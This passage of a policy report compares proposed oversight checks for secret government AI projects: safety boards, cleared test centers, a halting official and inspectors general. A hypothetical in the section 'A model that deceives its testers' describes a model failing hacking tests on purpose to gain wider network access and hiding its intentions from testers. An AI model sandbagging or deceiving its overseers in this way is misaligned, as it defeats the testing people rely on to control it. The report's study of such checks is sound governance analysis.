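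Restrictions are usually the least secret entries. The public already knew about the 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in 2026 and the two-week limited release of GPT-5.6. Customers would have learned more from a notice giving the reason than they could work out themselves, while an adversary would not have learned much more. Models the government built for its own use would be harder to include, because officials may regard their existence as secret.

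The sample still would not show whether the reviews were good. The report would need a page that defines a review and an incident, lists the kinds of danger the testers looked for, and states whether the threshold had changed since the previous year, without giving its value. Without that statement about the threshold, officials could raise it to reduce the number of covered models and make the drop look like progress.

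De Mooy also proposes that officials who fail to report be required to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that after repeated failures the reviewing authority expire unless Congress renews it. Section 702 is a discouraging precedent because collection continued under an existing court order after it expired. Expiry also puts pressure only on officials who want to keep the authority. The threat might work on the NSA, which wants access to the models, but letting the authority expire would end the safety tests along with the secrecy.

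## Proposed checks for a classified AI project

Officials usually publish statistics and rulings too late to affect a training run in progress. Several researchers have proposed checks that would work inside a secret or government-run AI project while it was building a model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The public knows of no such project yet, and Congress has not enacted any of the checks below.

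The most detailed plan is Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). She interviewed experts on AI safety and governance about how to make a government project less dangerous, and takes no position on whether there should be one. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Mingyan Liu, and De Mooy's proposals instead cover testing commercial models under Executive Order 14409.

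| Proposed check | Members | What they see | What they can stop | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety board (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Civilian experts on catastrophic AI risk | Data centers, information and staff, with the access of an on-site contractor | Large training runs and risky internal uses | Executive branch officials; no set reports to Congress |
| Cleared test centers (Federation of American Scientists) | Scientists at federally funded research centers | The model and the classified benchmark | Nothing | Their Pentagon sponsor and the NSA director |
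| Halting official (Hastings-Woodhouse) | A senior employee, in rotation | As little of the model as possible | One training run, when technical staff ask | The project's audit and risk teams, then the board |
| Special inspector general (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Auditors with AI expertise | The project's records | Nothing | The agency head and Congress |
| Expiry (De Mooy) | Congress | What officials report | The authority to review models | An inspector general or Congress, if reports lapse |

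### A board that must approve each step

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create the board and make its decisions binding. She suggests appointing members in the same way as those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. No more than three of that board's five members may belong to one party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. But the nuclear board can only make recommendations, whereas hers could refuse permission at four points:

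1. before the main training, called pre-training, begins;
2. after pre-training, before staff refine the model;
3. before staff use the model for work inside the project;
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each point, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe in a particular setting. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

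De Mooy recommends the opposite default for the government's reviews of commercial models. If a review passed its deadline, the company could release its model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Both defaults make the government justify itself, because De Mooy wants to protect a private company from officials who stall, while Hastings-Woodhouse wants to protect the public from a government project. Under De Mooy's default, a dangerous model could be released because the reviewers were slow.

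The board's default would also give it some protection from the president. Surveillance continued after the privacy board lost its quorum in 2025, but the AI project would stop if the safety board had too few members to vote. A president who wanted the project would therefore have to keep enough seats filled, but could fill them with allies.

Choosing the members would be contentious. Hastings-Woodhouse wants people who understand catastrophic risks from AI, and warns that a good publication record in machine learning does not guarantee this. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic AI safety concepts. Respondents who knew the concepts worried more, so critics could reasonably say her criterion selects for worried people.

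She also concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. If the board applied its standard strictly, it would probably have to pause the project at some point, perhaps for a long time.

### Cleared test teams

Liu objects to letting the NSA both help write the benchmark and judge models against it. She would have federally funded research centers test the models instead. Nonprofits or universities run these centers, mainly for government sponsors. She names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers already have staff with security clearances and secure computers, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

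A developer would give its model directly to one of the centers. The center would test it on an isolated network and keep complete logs. For each standard, the center would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA director would still make the final decision.

The memo puts the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations a year at the start. The later figures come to roughly $1.5 million per evaluation. Liu rejects CAISI as the tester partly because its budget is too small, but Congress could give CAISI the same money. Her better argument is that the centers already have the classified facilities.

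The centers would be independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon, which funds the centers and also wants to use the models. The Federation of American Scientists memo acknowledges that they are "not perfectly insulated". It says the NSA director should document each decision but gives nobody the power to overrule those decisions.

Liu's centers would take over the testing, so each model would still get only one assessment. A rival team would provide a second by testing the same model separately. The CIA tried something similar in 1976, when it gave outside experts, known as Team B, the same secret intelligence on Soviet forces that its own analysts had used. Team B reached more alarming conclusions, many of which later proved exaggerated. A dispute over an AI model should be easier to settle than the one over Soviet forces if one team can show the model doing something dangerous,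 but it would be just as hard if both teams had failed to make the model misbehave and disagreed about what that meant.

### Stopping a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, stop a training run by asking a designated official to halt it. That official would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt through this official, because the data centers would have no outside connection for a remote switch.

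Similarly, Toyota factory workers can pull a cord to stop a production line, and Naval Reactors' representatives can stop unsafe work at shipyards. An employee who opposes the AI project or works for a rival state could use this power to sabotage it. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring more senior approval the longer a halt lasted. She also considers letting staff request a halt but not order one, which would protect better against sabotage but might be too slow if a model were already escaping.

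For urgent warnings, she suggests a system modeled on CRITIC, which the government uses to send critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She proposes that the NSA transmit the warnings, which would be a poor choice if the NSA also ran the project.

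### A dedicated inspector general

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that private AI developers should have a team, independent of senior management, that continually assesses how they manage risk and reports to the board of directors. Hastings-Woodhouse adapts this idea to government. She doubts that the Pentagon's inspector general or the GAO has enough AI expertise, and suggests a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

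The auditors could also hear technical dissent from employees. Under a process modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, a three-person panel would review each case, ideally with members from outside the employee's chain of command. A surrogate could argue the case so that the employee stayed anonymous.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) explains that courts could not do this work because they can check whether an agency produced the right documents, but not whether the documents are accurate. The article recommends combining audit units inside agencies with inspectors general, the GAO and, for the systems with the greatest impact, a central reviewer modeled on the White House office that reviews major regulations. That model would work badly for a secret project the White House was promoting. A special inspector general would be more independent of the project's sponsors,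 but the president could still dismiss one.

### Expiry and shared control

The threat of expiry would probably work better on a secret AI project than on the testing scheme, because the project's managers would want it to continue. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends that the first AGI project have explicitly temporary governance, to be followed by permanent arrangements. It favors a coalition of democratic countries with fixed voting shares over a single government. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adds that partner countries would probably insist on checks because each would fear losing power to the others. A president would also find partner countries harder to dismiss than a board, though including them would expose more of the project's secrets.

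A model could behave safely in tests and still have a secret loyalty, meaning that someone has trained it to serve one person or group. A board of safety experts might miss this danger. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends examining models, their training data and their code for such loyalties, and making security strong enough to stop even senior executives from creating them. It also recommends that developers share information about capabilities and computing use, and give several independent parties access to the capabilities themselves.

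Congress could impose some of these rules without a separate AI law. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points to the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass even when it passes little else.

### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose the NSA is secretly training a model for its own use and has finished pre-training. While staff are refining and testing the model, a tester reads its written reasoning and finds that the model has been failing hacking tests on purpose so that staff will connect it to a larger network. Her managers want to carry on.

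No existing law specifically covers a model that deceives its testers, and none requires the NSA to stop. The agency must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", but the law sets no deadline, and officials would judge whether the discovery was important enough to report. Under the government's voluntary October practices, the NSA should report the incident to CAISI and to itself.

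If the managers stay silent, the tester can file an urgent-concern complaint with the intelligence community's inspector general, who might reject it as a policy disagreement. Otherwise, if she files at once and everyone meets the 14-day and seven-day deadlines, the committees hear of it within three weeks. They could then question officials, issue subpoenas and try to cut off funding, but they could not order the NSA to stop training the model.

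If the Pentagon ran the project as a waived program outside the intelligence agencies, the tester could not use this procedure, and only a few legislators would know the program existed. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a pending bill described by De Mooy, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress after receiving a report of a serious incident. The bill would help only if someone were required to report the NSA's incident to Commerce.

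Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the tester asks the designated official to stop the run, and the official does so that morning. Within an hour she sends her reasons to the project's audit and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, the board and a senior executive branch official hear about it within several more hours. To resume, the technical team would need a new safety case and probably a supermajority of the board. That case would be hard to make because the model's earlier test results are no longer reliable evidence.

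This is far faster than the process under existing law, but it does not include Congress, which might first learn of the halt from an inspector general's regular report, up to six months later. Congress could require the board to notify the intelligence committees within a fixed number of days.

Liu's memo covers only commercial models, so the government would have to extend it to government models. A research center that had not built the model would have less reason to overlook the deception. It could mark the hacking result "undetermined" and explain that the low scores were unreliable. It would then report to its Pentagon sponsor and to the NSA director, whose agency owns the model. But nobody would have to stop the training or tell Congress. The center's evidence would be more useful to a board that could act on it.

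In all three versions, somebody first has to notice the deception. If the model had also concealed its intentions in its written reasoning, the tester might have had nothing to report.

### Objections

A president racing a rival state might think every halt helps the rival, though short halts would cause little delay. In a 90-day training run, stopping for an hour every week would take up about 0.6 percent of the time, plus the time needed to restart. A refusal by the board could delay the project by months. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and thinks the government should be ready to abandon the race if it can't build the technology safely.

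She would also have a separate body estimate how close the rival was, because the people building the model would have a reason to exaggerate. Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to think that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. The rival's speed may also depend on what the United States does. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* discusses how much China would speed up in response to an American project. The case for accepting delay is clearest when a model is known to deceive its testers, since the military could not rely on it either.

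Adding overseers also adds people who could leak. If a project already had 2,000 cleared workers, a board and staff of 50 would increase that number by 2.5 percent, but each of the 50 could reveal more than an ordinary engineer because they would see across compartments. Using existing officials would reduce the added risk, and the Federation of American Scientists has pointed out that inspectors general already hold the clearances they need. Excluding legislators does not necessarily keep out spies. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* observes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, although a few congressional leaders did in fact know about it.

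Overseers who spend years inside a program may come to share its goals, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Giving the board and the inspector general separate staffs and different superiors would help, because the project would have to win over both. Better tools would also make overseers less dependent on the project's staff for explanations. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* offers the company's technology to oversight bodies and states that authorized reviewers should be able to understand how AI contributed to a government decision. If OpenAI's models were under review, the overseers would need another company's tools.

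Some critics think no set of internal checks would be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judges that an American national project would be unacceptably dangerous. It rates the risk of misuse by outsiders as low, but the risks of lost control, war and lasting authoritarian rule as high. Barnett and Scher want countries to build the capacity to halt frontier AI development together, and eventually to halt it. Hastings-Woodhouse shares part of this aim, since she would fund research on verifying an agreement to halt.

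The AI Futures Project proposes a compromise that accepts some secrecy. The public would know what the latest systems can do and could watch and criticize the people making the hardest decisions. Outside scientists could do safety research on the newest models and challenge the safety case, but the models' weights would stay protected. Hickok makes a related comparison with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and keeps records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review.

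In response to such calls, Liu says she thinks the security agencies named in the order are unlikely to hand any of their work to public-facing bodies, so cleared research centers are the best compromise available. A safety board could go further by publishing its conclusions and reasoning while keeping the weights and dangerous details secret. It could not do so for an unacknowledged program, because outside scientists cannot challenge the safety case for a model they have never heard of.
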